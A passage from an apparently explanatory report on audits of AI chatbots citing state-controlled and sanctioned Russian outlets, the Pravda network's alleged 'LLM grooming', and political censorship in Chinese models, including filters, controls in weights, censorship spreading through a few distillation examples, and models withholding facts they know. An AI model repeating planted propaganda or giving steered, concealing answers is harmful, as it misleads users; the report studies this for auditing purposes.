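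The difference between languages may have little to do with the models, because a search in Russian mostly finds pages in Russian, and the state controls many of the outlets that publish them. The audit also used real questions, not translations of the same ones, and people who write in Mandarin may more often ask about events in China that only Chinese outlets have covered. Asking each assistant the same translated questions and saving its search results would show how much of the difference remains after accounting for both factors.

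### Why a test across countries found no preference

Carragher and Carley found no significant preference for state-controlled outlets in national-language answers when they treated each country as a single observation. Across the ten countries with enough data, the median ratio of citations to traffic was 2.71, with a confidence interval of 0.14 to 9.87. The ratio was above 1 in seven countries and below 1 in three. The p-value was 0.492, so a pattern at least this uneven would appear about half the time if there were no preference.

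This is compatible with the pooled result because the two calculations weight the data differently. The pooled figure gives every citation equal weight, so it mostly describes Russia and China, which supplied 58% of all citations and over 90% of those to state-controlled outlets. The test across countries gives Ukraine the same weight as Russia, although Ukraine's ratio of 87.43 comes from one citation of an outlet with almost no traffic. A real tendency in Russia and China can therefore dominate the pooled figure but barely show up in the test across countries.

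The comparisons also use different baselines. The 1.65 figure compares state-controlled outlets with commercial ones, while the cross-country test compares state-controlled outlets with their own traffic. Measured against traffic, the pooled result was 1.01, which shows no preference either.

The researchers give a fairly narrow confidence interval for the 1.65, from 1.46 to 1.87, which could be too narrow if it treats citations as independent, since one answer may cite several pages from the same outlet. They acknowledge that statistical claims based on the Search Arena data are hard to defend, and they present their findings on AI as hypotheses for later work. The data are good evidence that Russian and Chinese users see more state-controlled outlets when they ask in their own language, but only weakly support the broader claim that assistants favour state media around the world.

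### Russian state sources in answers about Ukraine

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's 2025 test covered one country's state media and one subject, and used translated questions. Its researchers put 15 questions in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, producing 300 answers (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). They used new accounts and, for languages other than English, connected through countries where people speak them.

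The audit asked three questions on each of five topics, which were NATO, peace talks, Ukrainian military recruitment, refugees and war crimes. On recruitment, the neutral question asked whether Ukraine was having trouble recruiting soldiers, and the biased one asked when Ukraine would surrender given its recruitment problems. In the third, labeled "malicious", a supposed journalist asked for examples of Ukraine doing things like grabbing men off the street to conscript them.

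Nearly 18% of the answers cited at least one "Russian state-attributed" source. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. ChatGPT cited the most of these sources overall, and nearly three times as many for malicious questions as for neutral ones. Grok cited about the same number for each type of question. Gemini cited the fewest and sometimes declined to answer on safety grounds.

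The term "state-attributed source" covers government channels, state-controlled outlets such as RT, and sites with concealed links to the state. Gemini, for instance, cited a report by Russia's Foreign Ministry about alleged Ukrainian crimes. Citing the ministry could mislead a reader about those alleged crimes but could be appropriate in an answer about Russia's demands in peace talks. The test counted both kinds of citation the same way and did not measure how often the answers agreed with the sources they cited.

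The definition also missed some Russian influence because it excluded influencers. Grok quoted posts by pro-Russian influencers who often share RT's content. Other definitions would produce different totals again. *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI news answers, for example, flags RT, Xinhua and Al Jazeera as state-controlled, but not the BBC or government websites that publish official records.

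Language made little difference in this test. Russian state-attributed sources were cited in 12 of 60 answers each for Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each for French and German. The test did not include Russian, so these results are compatible with the large gap for Russian in the Search Arena data. The Russian state also publishes a lot in English, and many of the pages cited in the Spanish and Italian answers were in English.

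The topic of the question mattered more. Almost a quarter of the answers about military recruitment cited a Russian state-attributed source, and questions about peace talks produced twice as many such citations as questions about refugees. For questions about war crimes, assistants could find United Nations press releases and Reuters reports. Maristany de las Casas suggests that Russian sources appear more often when search results include fewer good alternatives.

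### Asking for a sanctioned outlet by name

Later audits have focused on outlets under European Union sanctions. In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders directly asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other sanctioned Russian outlets. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied summaries, headlines, links and word-for-word excerpts, and did not consistently mention the sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Google's Gemini and Mistral's Vibe resisted at first but complied after repeated requests, while Meta AI refused.

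Poukhli (2026) reports in *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia’s sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* that the chatbot produced some of the summaries after opening pages stating that the outlets were under sanctions. Even then, it did not always include a warning.

Reporters Without Borders argues that the EU sanctions are failing and wants the European Commission to investigate. OpenAI replied that it took the findings seriously and would look more closely at them. Meta AI refused to provide RT's headlines, which shows that a company can block such requests. However, a user who asks for RT's headlines knows their source, and so runs less risk of being misled than one who asks a general question and receives RT's account without noticing where it came from.

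A test by the British think tank Demos is closer to the second situation. Its researchers took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of Russia's Wagner mercenaries, founded the foundation, and the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. The researchers put questions based on these claims to five models in English, German and French (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*).

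About 52% of the answers rejected or debunked the claims in some way. Another 16.6% endorsed them, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of a debate, and 30.9% discussed the subject without revealing that a source was under sanctions. GPT-4.1 Mini cited the group as evidence that processed human meat was going to Ukrainian warehouses. The claims were deliberately lurid, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary questions about the war. OpenAI objected that its model had been retired and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral also said the model tested was different from its consumer product.

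Such citations send readers to sanctioned sites. In the last quarter of 2025, AI chatbots generated at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites, including RT and Sputnik, according to Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026). That is about 100,000 a month across all eight, far fewer than the estimated 14.4 million monthly visits to RT's site alone in early 2025. Visits understate the effect, though, because most people read an assistant's answer without opening its links. Carragher and Carley cite an estimate that users click about one AI citation in twenty.

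A filter that blocks a sanctioned site's address does not catch copies of its articles on other sites. ChatGPT answered questions in Italian, Spanish and German by citing an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had republished, and the article appeared alongside reliable sources on alleged Ukrainian war crimes. A service that labels sources must also recognise the original publisher before it can warn the user. ISD's *Popular chatbots are citing Russian state propaganda* quotes Maristany de las Casas, who favours explaining why an outlet is under sanctions as well as removing content.

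### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network republishes this kind of material on about 150 websites, which copy and translate articles from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The French agency Viginum has traced the network's administration to a company in Crimea. By one estimate, the network publishes about 20,000 articles every two days. Few people read them, and one of its English-language sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month.

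NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025) argued that the network's intended readers are machines. According to NewsGuard, the network practises "LLM grooming", filling the web with false claims so that models will learn them in training or find them in searches. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told a conference there that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

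NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for evading safeguards. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, and seven of them linked directly to Pravda articles.

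Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a much less alarming conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They entered 13 prompts in the web versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, running four separate copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. People then checked whether each answer supported the false claim and whether it linked to Pravda sites.

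| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 45: 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13: five from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, five on obscure claims from Pravda sites |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the false claim | 151 (33.6%) | 21 (5.0%) |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 56 (12.4%) | 34 (8.2%) |

The studies differ by a factor of almost seven on how often chatbots supported the claims, but much less on how often they linked to the network. Part of the first difference comes from scoring, because NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. The prompts and chatbots also differed, and NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or the results for each chatbot.

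In NewsGuard's audit, 56 answers linked directly to Pravda, so at least 95 of the 151 misleading answers had no such link. Some of those answers may still have relied on the network, since two of the chatbots do not cite sources. But the false claims originated with state media and influencers, so a chatbot could have picked them up elsewhere.

An answer can also include a link while rejecting the claim. In the Harvard study, only four of the 34 answers with links used Pravda to support a claim. Of the other 30, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation, and a third described "conflicting reports". The answers describing conflicting reports are a fair cause for concern because they present a propaganda site as one side of an ordinary disagreement.

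### Missing coverage as an explanation

Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the Pravda links to "data voids", subjects that reliable sources have barely covered. An assistant that searches for such a subject finds whatever exists, even if nobody has tried to manipulate the assistant. They argue that if grooming were working broadly, Pravda links should also appear in answers to ordinary questions about the war.

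Their results fit this argument. The five obscure prompts produced 20 links to the network in 160 answers, the five NewsGuard prompts produced 14 in 160, and the three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none in 96. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found only two such links in the 300 answers it examined, which were mostly about well-covered subjects.

However, three prompts are a small sample of well-known claims, and the researchers took the obscure prompts from Pravda stories, so a search was likely to find those stories. Almost all the links came from Copilot. A lack of coverage alone should have led the other chatbots to produce similar numbers of links, so differences in the chatbots' search systems or in how they choose sources probably matter too.

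An operator could also exploit missing coverage by deliberately publishing on neglected subjects, where it will face no competition. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda does this, because it translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not other media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes millions of articles a year will be the only source on many obscure subjects even if it doesn't target them. Riddle, a website on Russian affairs, likewise argues that the Harvard results do not contradict NewsGuard's broader finding.

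Both studies examined finished chatbots, most of which could search, so neither tested whether the Pravda network has affected pretraining. To test that, researchers would have to turn search off and compare models trained before and after the network grew. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes how the network could gain influence indirectly, since Wikipedia articles and X's Community Notes also cite its sites.

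GDI's October 2026 test shows how two newer models handle missing coverage. Its researchers chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media had hardly mentioned. For contested or false claims, they collected 128 answers from each model:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of these, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
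| Of these, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |

Claude and Mistral repeated the claims equally often but differed in how often they presented them as true. Across all 128 answers, Claude did so in about 20% and Mistral in about 34%. These figures describe how the models behave in data voids and do not measure how often users encounter such voids.

One question was whether Russia had taken control of the village of Volnoye in Ukraine. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Defence Ministry and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing that ministry. Identifying this shared source matters because models in laboratory tests tend to treat repetition as evidence. Across eight answers, Mistral variously found no evidence for the claim, repeated it with a warning, attributed it without comment and stated it as fact, so an auditor who asked only once could have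 reported any of the four.

GDI states that the capture did not happen and that this is why mainstream outlets did not cover it. Inferring from the lack of coverage that it did not happen would be risky, because news organisations fail to report many real events in small villages. Claude told the user who made the claim and that no independent source had confirmed it, so it neither accepted the claim nor treated the lack of coverage as proof that it was false.

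The researchers also tried excluding 191 sites linked to hostile states from Claude's search results. These sites appeared in the results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the exclusion list and for one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 out of 34. The sample is too small to show that exclusion lists don't work, but it does show that answers can cite fewer of these sites without being more accurate. Other sites may have carried the same claims, or Claude may have accepted the premise of the question.

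### Assistants built in China and Russia

Citation audits have focused on American assistants. Carragher and Carley studied only American systems, so their result for China describes how American assistants treat Chinese outlets and can't show whether DeepSeek or Alice relies more on its own country's state media. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders tested DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen, but mainly for refusals and official framing.

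DeepSeek's results in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test are an exception, though they concern Russian sources. Despite its Chinese origin, DeepSeek was not the heaviest user of Russian state sources. It cited 13 Russian sources, fewer than ChatGPT, and eight of those came from two answers. They included RT, Sputnik, the Foundation to Battle Injustice and the Strategic Culture Foundation, which has ties to Russia's foreign intelligence service. None appeared in its answers to German questions. With so few citations, one unusual search could change the total considerably.

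An audit of how often AI assistants cite domestic sources would have to account for which sources a country's search engines return. If an engine in China leaves out blocked foreign newspapers, even a model with no preference among outlets will mostly cite the domestic press. Researchers could separate the model's preferences from the search engine's effect by connecting DeepSeek's open-weight model to an international search engine and an American model to a Chinese one, and asking both the same questions. If the citations depended mainly on the search engine, changing the model would make little difference.

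### Paywalls and crawler bans

Many independent publishers have blocked the crawlers that collect training data. It is reasonable to expect a similar effect on searches, because an assistant that can't open a newspaper's article may use a free one from a state-controlled outlet instead. No citation audit described here tests this directly.

Carragher and Carley's national-language data partly fit the idea that paywalls and crawler bans reduce citations of independent outlets. Commercial outlets received fewer citations than expected from their traffic, while state-controlled outlets did not. But in the English-language data, public-service broadcasters also received fewer than expected, with a median ratio of actual to expected citations between 0.01 and 0.69, depending on the assistant. Most of these broadcasters have no paywall, so paywalls can't explain the shortfall, although crawler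 bans might. State-controlled outlets also had no general advantage in English, even though independent publishers have as much reason to block crawlers in English as in other languages.

A direct test would compare an assistant's citations before and after publishers block its crawler. Some publishers block one company and license their articles to another, so researchers could also compare two assistants on the same day. If state-controlled outlets gained citations only in the assistant that had lost access, the block would be the likely cause. Researchers would also need to check the text of the answers, because an assistant may repeat a newspaper's reporting from a free copy and cite the copy.

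## Where the political controls sit inside a model or service

Audits rarely show where a political control sits, because an answer and its links show only the combined result of everything that shaped them. To locate these controls, researchers have intercepted the traffic between chatbots and users, run downloaded models without the provider's software, and examined the activity inside the models. A control's location determines whether it comes with a downloaded model.

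### Filters around five Chinese chat services

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, tested five services in March 2025. They wrote 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and asked each service all 240 versions five times. They also decrypted the traffic reaching their own browser to read text that the service sent but the browser did not display.

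The services blocked questions on arrival, after a web search, or while sending the answer:

| Service | Versions blocked at least once, of 240 | Most common point of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | During or after the answer (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | 117 | During or after the answer (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 | During or after the answer (62%) |
| Qwen | 62 | On arrival (74%) |
| Doubao | 14 | On arrival (89%) |

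Filters on incoming questions were very consistent. Except at Baidu, which almost never blocked questions on arrival, a service that blocked a question this way once did so in all five runs. Filters on answers were much less consistent. In 349 cases across the services, a filter blocked the answer to a question at least once, but it did so every time in only 29 of them. Answer filters depend on what the model happens to write, so a user who asks again may get an answer.

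The intercepted traffic shows that the model often answered before the filter acted. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, a correct answer naming Xi Jinping reached their computer, and then a warning about inappropriate content replaced it on the screen. The answers that DeepSeek and Qwen withdrew were, on average, nearly as long as those they let through.

The filters did not catch everything, and the models sometimes gave an official line even when no filter intervened. Qwen was asked five times in simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, was dismissed. In four runs, it cited the official announcement and reports of an affair. In the other, it wrote that Qin had not been dismissed and had changed posts in a "normal cadre rotation". Ablove and colleagues attribute such answers to post-training. If they are right, a control in the model's weights can make an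 official answer more likely without making it certain.

The team found the same blocking methods when they connected from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, so the filters also apply to foreign users of the hosted services.

### Foreign sources in the search results

These tests also show that Chinese services retrieve foreign sources, at least for users abroad. Seven of the 33 domains that appeared most often in the five services' results, including Wikipedia and *The New York Times*, are inaccessible in mainland China. Tests from inside the mainland might give different results.

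One might expect a service to block an answer because the search returned such a site. The figures give only weak support for that:

| Service | All completed searches that ended in a block | Those that returned Wikipedia | Those that returned the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 78% | 85% | 78% |
| Kimi | 33% | 41% | 54% |
| Qwen | 5% | 9% | 7% |

DeepSeek blocked most answers after a search, regardless of which sites it found. Kimi blocked answers clearly more often when the BBC appeared in the results, but the BBC is also more likely to appear in results for the most sensitive questions. To separate the effect of the source from the effect of the question, researchers would have to keep the question fixed and change only the pages the service retrieves.

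### Controls in DeepSeek R1's weights

Running a downloaded model removes the service's filters, so any control that remains must be in the weights. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's R1, which normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. They collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored and that three American models did not treat as unsafe. R1 skipped its reasoning for all of them, giving a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refusing in the rest.

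The researchers kept only questions that R1 had censored, so the collection can't show how often R1 censors in general. It is more useful for comparing languages and models. R1 censored 99.6% of the same questions in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4% of them in English. Some of the gap between R1 and V3 is to be expected, since the researchers selected the questions based on R1's responses, not V3's.

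Alibaba's QwQ-32B seemed to have most of its controls outside the weights. The downloaded version clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions, while the version on Alibaba's website was much stricter. But Naseh and colleagues report only clear refusals for QwQ, so the downloaded version may also have given steered answers that they did not count.

R1's controls also depended on the task. The researchers asked it to summarise or translate 1,965 articles that censors had deleted from the Chinese internet, along with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and found no censorship. A company that uses R1 only to summarise documents might therefore never notice the controls on the model's answers to direct questions.

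### Whether distilled models inherit the controls

Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into six smaller models, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. When Naseh and colleagues tested these models on their 10,030 questions, each model censored its answers to at most 0.3% of them.

The controls could have been lost because distillation transfers them poorly, or because DeepSeek's examples contained few political questions. To find out which, the researchers distilled a Qwen model themselves, using 1,000 reasoning examples and some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 such answers, the new model censored 95.5% of 200 other questions about Taiwan. With ten, it censored 82%, or 98.5% if the ten were identical refusals. The censorship also spread to other sensitive subjects, while scores in mathematics and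 science changed little. So a small number of political examples is enough to pass on the control, and tests of general ability would probably not reveal it.

Later evidence suggests that the released distilled models were under more political control than the 0.3% figure implies. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked the 7-billion-parameter distilled model sensitive questions in Chinese, and human reviewers classed 78% of its answers as propaganda. Naseh and colleagues had tested the distilled models only in English and looked for refusals and stock answers. The propaganda may not have come from R1, because this model is built on Qwen, and reviewers classed 94% of answers from another Qwen model of the same size as propaganda.

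### Detecting a topic and responding to it

Frank distinguishes between detecting that a question is politically sensitive and "routing", which is how a model has learned to respond to such questions. An audit can't separate these two processes. Two models could detect the same topic equally well, but one might answer factually and the other repeat an official position.

Frank used probes to test whether models detect sensitive questions. A probe is a simple classifier that sorts questions into groups using the numbers a model computes while processing them. In all nine models, probes perfectly separated 24 sensitive questions from 24 matched ones.

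That result means very little, because the probes also perfectly separated food from technology, and even separated questions that Frank had labelled at random. One straight line can divide three points on a sheet of paper into any two groups, provided the points are not in a line. More generally, a flat boundary in *d* dimensions can divide up to *d* + 1 points in any way, provided the points are not specially arranged. Frank had 48 points in roughly 4,000 dimensions, so a perfect boundary was almost guaranteed.

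In a harder test, the probe was trained on five sensitive topics and tested on a sixth. Its best accuracy was between 94% and 100% in eight models, compared with about 50% for random labels. The models had therefore learned something that sensitive topics have in common. The probe reached 99% on one of the eight, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, so detection alone does not indicate Chinese political training.

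Frank then weakened the internal signal for political sensitivity in four models to see whether their answers changed. Refusals stopped, which suggests that the signal helps cause them. Frank concludes that three of the models then answered correctly, but the coded answers show a smaller change. Accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive answers in line with official positions fell from six to four.

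The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, got worse. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and only about 1% of its answers were accurate. Frank infers that in this model the control is entangled with the knowledge it suppresses. Damage from the intervention may also have contributed, since 19% of the answers were incoherent.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that Chinese models refused the same political request more often when it concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. The models were also more likely to refuse requests that would help people organise, even peacefully and in support of the government. They refused some plain criticism too, although they could distinguish it from organising. Liu and colleagues could not separate the effects of filters from those of weights, but the difference between countries also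 appeared in open-weight models.

### How Qwen moved from refusals to steered answers

To measure steering, Frank had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score answers from 1 (neutral and informative) to 5 (pure propaganda). On 16 pointed questions in Chinese, two Qwen3.5 models averaged 5.00 and the distilled DeepSeek model averaged 3.54. Of two models from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, GLM-Z1 averaged 3.75 and GLM-4 averaged 1.08. All the models scored about 1 on matched questions about Western events, such as the shooting of student protesters at Kent State University in Ohio. Those questions were in English, so language may explain some of the difference.

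Frank's headline finding is that successive Qwen models replaced refusals with steered answers. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, found a similar change in Qwen models that read images. They used photographs and the names of people and events, in Chinese and English, and collected 2,412 answers from each generation:

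| Qwen generation | Refusals, Frank | Steering score, Frank | Refusals, Yang and colleagues | Steered answers, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | Not tested | Not tested | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 0 of 16 | 5.00 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Frank's figures are weak evidence of a trend. Refusals rose before they fell, the changes involve only a few answers, and the steering score was already high in Qwen2.5. Gemini's scores may also be too high. In a related task, it classed 45% of answers as evading the subject in line with official positions, while a human reviewer classed 16% that way.

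Yang and colleagues have much better evidence. Their main LLM judge tended to undercount steered answers, catching only 44% of those that most human experts considered steered, so the true rates are probably higher. But the models also differ in size and design, and the later ones write answers about four times as long, which leaves more room for framing. Later models may also recognise more of the photographs, and a model that can't tell what a picture shows is unlikely to give the official account of it.

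The two studies tested the same Qwen3.5 model, with very different results. Frank's questions were all in Chinese and were accusatory or provocative, while most of the image study's prompts asked for a neutral description. The score of 5.00 therefore does not mean that everything this model writes about China is propaganda.

Tests that count refusals miss this change because they pass any fluent answer, regardless of its content. One model in the image study described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a "military parade". A search for typical refusal phrases found 73% of the explicit refusals in that study but only 4.6% of the steered answers. A developer that trained a model to give the official account instead of refusing would appear, on such a test, to have reduced censorship.

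### The rules that Qwen3 wrote out

If a model has learned to favour one country, its written reasoning might show how. In the China Media Project test, researchers gave Qwen3 an opening sentence to complete, and it wrote rules for praising China but neutral rules for the United States, Kenya and Belgium. When the researchers asked about reputations for human rights, its rules for China were to avoid negative language and any reference to Western standards, while its rules for other countries were to include both good and bad points.

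The model may have invented these rules to suit the opening sentence. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that when censored models were given a text contrasting a censored AI with an unbiased one, they often continued it by writing both parts, including false statements of the kind a censored AI would make. A suitable opening can therefore lead a model to play the part of a censored system.

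Some of Qwen3's rules look invented. The rules for Kenya and Belgium included avoiding political or sensitive topics, but Alibaba had no obvious reason to train its model to be careful about Belgium. The list is therefore poor evidence of the instructions Alibaba used.

The difference between countries is harder to dismiss, because the same opening produced positive rules only for China. The model's weights must somehow connect China with praise. That connection could come from post-training, or from web text about Chinese censorship that taught the model how a Chinese chatbot is supposed to behave. Giving the same opening to an American model would help separate these explanations. If that model also wrote positive rules for China and neutral ones for Belgium, the rules would be weak evidence about Alibaba's training. China Media Project acknowledges that its method is still being tested.

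### Missing and withheld knowledge

A model may give only the official account of an event because its training text contained no other. It may also have learned another account but not give it in response to ordinary questions. The answers could look identical in both cases.

Casademunt and colleagues tested whether two Qwen3 models withhold knowledge. They wrote 90 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, and used GPT-4.1-mini to compile more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might include. The smaller model stated 26% of these facts correctly over ten attempts at each question. After further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects, it stated 73%, so the additional facts must already have been in the weights.

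The larger Qwen3 model could also identify the false answers among its own, almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini could, when the researchers presented them as another model's work. It may have detected the style of official statements as well as factual errors, but the result fits the other evidence that it had learned the facts. It would be wrong to say that these models, at least, have "no memory" of Tiananmen Square, as a CBS News report said of Qwen.

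The study can't show how much of what a typical model omits is knowledge it withholds. It favoured questions that the model sometimes answered truthfully, which selects for subjects the model knows about. The model may not know the 27% of facts that never appeared, or it may have known them and not mentioned them. The reference facts also came from GPT-4.1-mini, so the study could not count facts that GPT-4.1-mini did not know or mention.

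Other results also suggest that models know about well-known events but withhold the information. A simple change to the prompt made R1 give full answers to 97.9% of the questions it had censored. GLM-Z1 answered questions about Tiananmen in detail in English but refused them in Chinese. Models, especially small ones, are more likely to lack knowledge of obscure people and local events. Missing knowledge may explain the false description of Liu Xiaobo in Pan and Xu's audit.

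A model can also learn a critical account but rarely give it. If its pretraining data contains the official account thousands of times and the critical one only occasionally, the model may usually give the official one even without post-training to suppress the other. Lin suggests comparing a model before and after fine-tuning while keeping external filters the same. With Qwen, this could show whether post-training made the official answers more common or whether they were already the most likely after pretraining.

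A model can learn what foreign reporters or human rights groups say about an event and still give answers that hardly reflect it. Its ordinary answers show how it uses those sources, but not whether it has learned from them. A developer may be able to recover knowledge the model withholds by retraining it on unrelated material, but has to supply knowledge it never learned through new training text or retrieved documents.

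Supplying documents may not get around a control that also affects how the model uses them. R1's uncensored summaries don't show whether this happens, because a summary only has to report what an article says. A better test of source trust would be to give R1 one of the deleted articles, ask it a direct question about the event, and check whether its answer follows the article or the official account.

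## What changes when a model is exported or adapted

Any control stored in a model's weights stays in the model when someone downloads it, and developers around the world now download Chinese models widely. Alibaba's Qwen models recorded more than 3 billion downloads in six months, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). In 2026, Google's open models had 418 million downloads and Meta's had 227 million. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models and counts over 300,000 derivatives, which other people have made by training or otherwise changing a Qwen model.

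Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, counted 444 million downloads of Alibaba's models by August 2025. Downloads are a better measure of interest than of use, since one automated system can download the same model thousands of times. Almost a quarter of the downloads were of one small model, from which developers had made only 115 fine-tuned versions. Hugging Face, the largest repository of open-weight models, listed 5,125 fine-tuned versions of all Alibaba's models, although press reports already put the number of derivatives at over 100,000. Compressed and merged copies may partly explain the difference.

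### Chinese models in American products

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword, they warn that anyone can download such a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They believe each product then carries the original model's training and behaviour, with no disclosure of the model's origin. They compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. That equipment spread because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it.

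Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes how three companies examined by the committees use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its programming tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an outside developer identified the underlying model. DoorDash had authorised and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately.

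The committee chairs accept that companies have ordinary reasons for choosing Chinese models. In a letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they mention competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation. American open-weight models were also weaker in the ranking the committees used, where the best came tenth, behind six Chinese models.

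In a letter to Airbnb, the chairs also objected to the models' politics, arguing that Chinese models manipulate some content and suppress other content, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*. This matters less for customer support than for a general chatbot, because guests rarely ask customer support about subjects such as Tiananmen. But an assistant describing a flat in Taipei might still use an official Chinese term for Taiwan, as some models in the Vals AI audit did during routine tasks.

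Researchers had already begun to test the chairs' larger claim, that a renamed derivative keeps the original's behaviour, and the best figures come from Japan.

### Japanese derivatives of Qwen

Ito and Takaguchi found 19 open-weight models that six Japanese companies had made from Qwen or DeepSeek models by the end of July 2025. A company usually continues the Chinese model's pretraining on Japanese text, then often fine-tunes it on examples that it seldom discloses. The researchers tested four Japanese derivatives of Qwen, without naming them, alongside 17 Chinese models and four versions of Meta's Llama.

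The researchers took 300 questions about subversion, the national image and separatism from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published to accompany the official safety requirements. Every model answered in simplified Chinese, and the researchers searched each answer for phrases of refusal, such as "I cannot answer", or reservation, such as "As an AI language model".

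| Models | Answers with a refusal or reservation |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models, average | 40.7% |
| Japanese derivative D | 35.7% |
| Japanese derivative C | 11.0% |
| Japanese derivatives A and B | 0% |
| Four Llama models, average | 5.8% |

On this measure, the chairs' claim fits derivative D fairly well but doesn't fit derivatives A and B at all. The nine Qwen models in the test scored between 29.7% and 67%, so A and B had probably lost much of their original behaviour. The four derivatives' average of 11.7% obscures the difference between D and these two.

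The developers had continued pretraining all four derivatives on Japanese text, so that step alone can't explain why the results varied. The type of model each developer started from might explain it. Developers often release both a base model, which has had little or no post-training, and a chat model, which has had much more. A company that starts from the base model has fewer refusals to remove. The 19 Japanese models seem to include some built from each kind, but the researchers withheld the names of the four they tested, so nobody else can check this explanation.

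The phrase search also misses some steered answers. Derivative C answered one question by calling Taiwan "an inseparable part of China", and D condemned the Uyghur independence movement as illegal and violent. At least in Ito and Takaguchi's translation, neither answer contains a phrase the search would have caught. A derivative could therefore score zero and still give some official answers. However, the researchers also read individual answers from A and B and confirmed that the political content had fallen.

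Some refusals may have had nothing to do with Chinese politics. One question asked how to use false information to build support for Uyghur independence, and another asked how to distort history on social media. A model trained not to help with disinformation might refuse both. Llama 2 13B refused 21.3% of the questions, almost twice as many as derivative C. The questions were also all in Chinese, so the test is better at finding what remains in the weights than at predicting what a Japanese customer would read.

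### What users read in other languages

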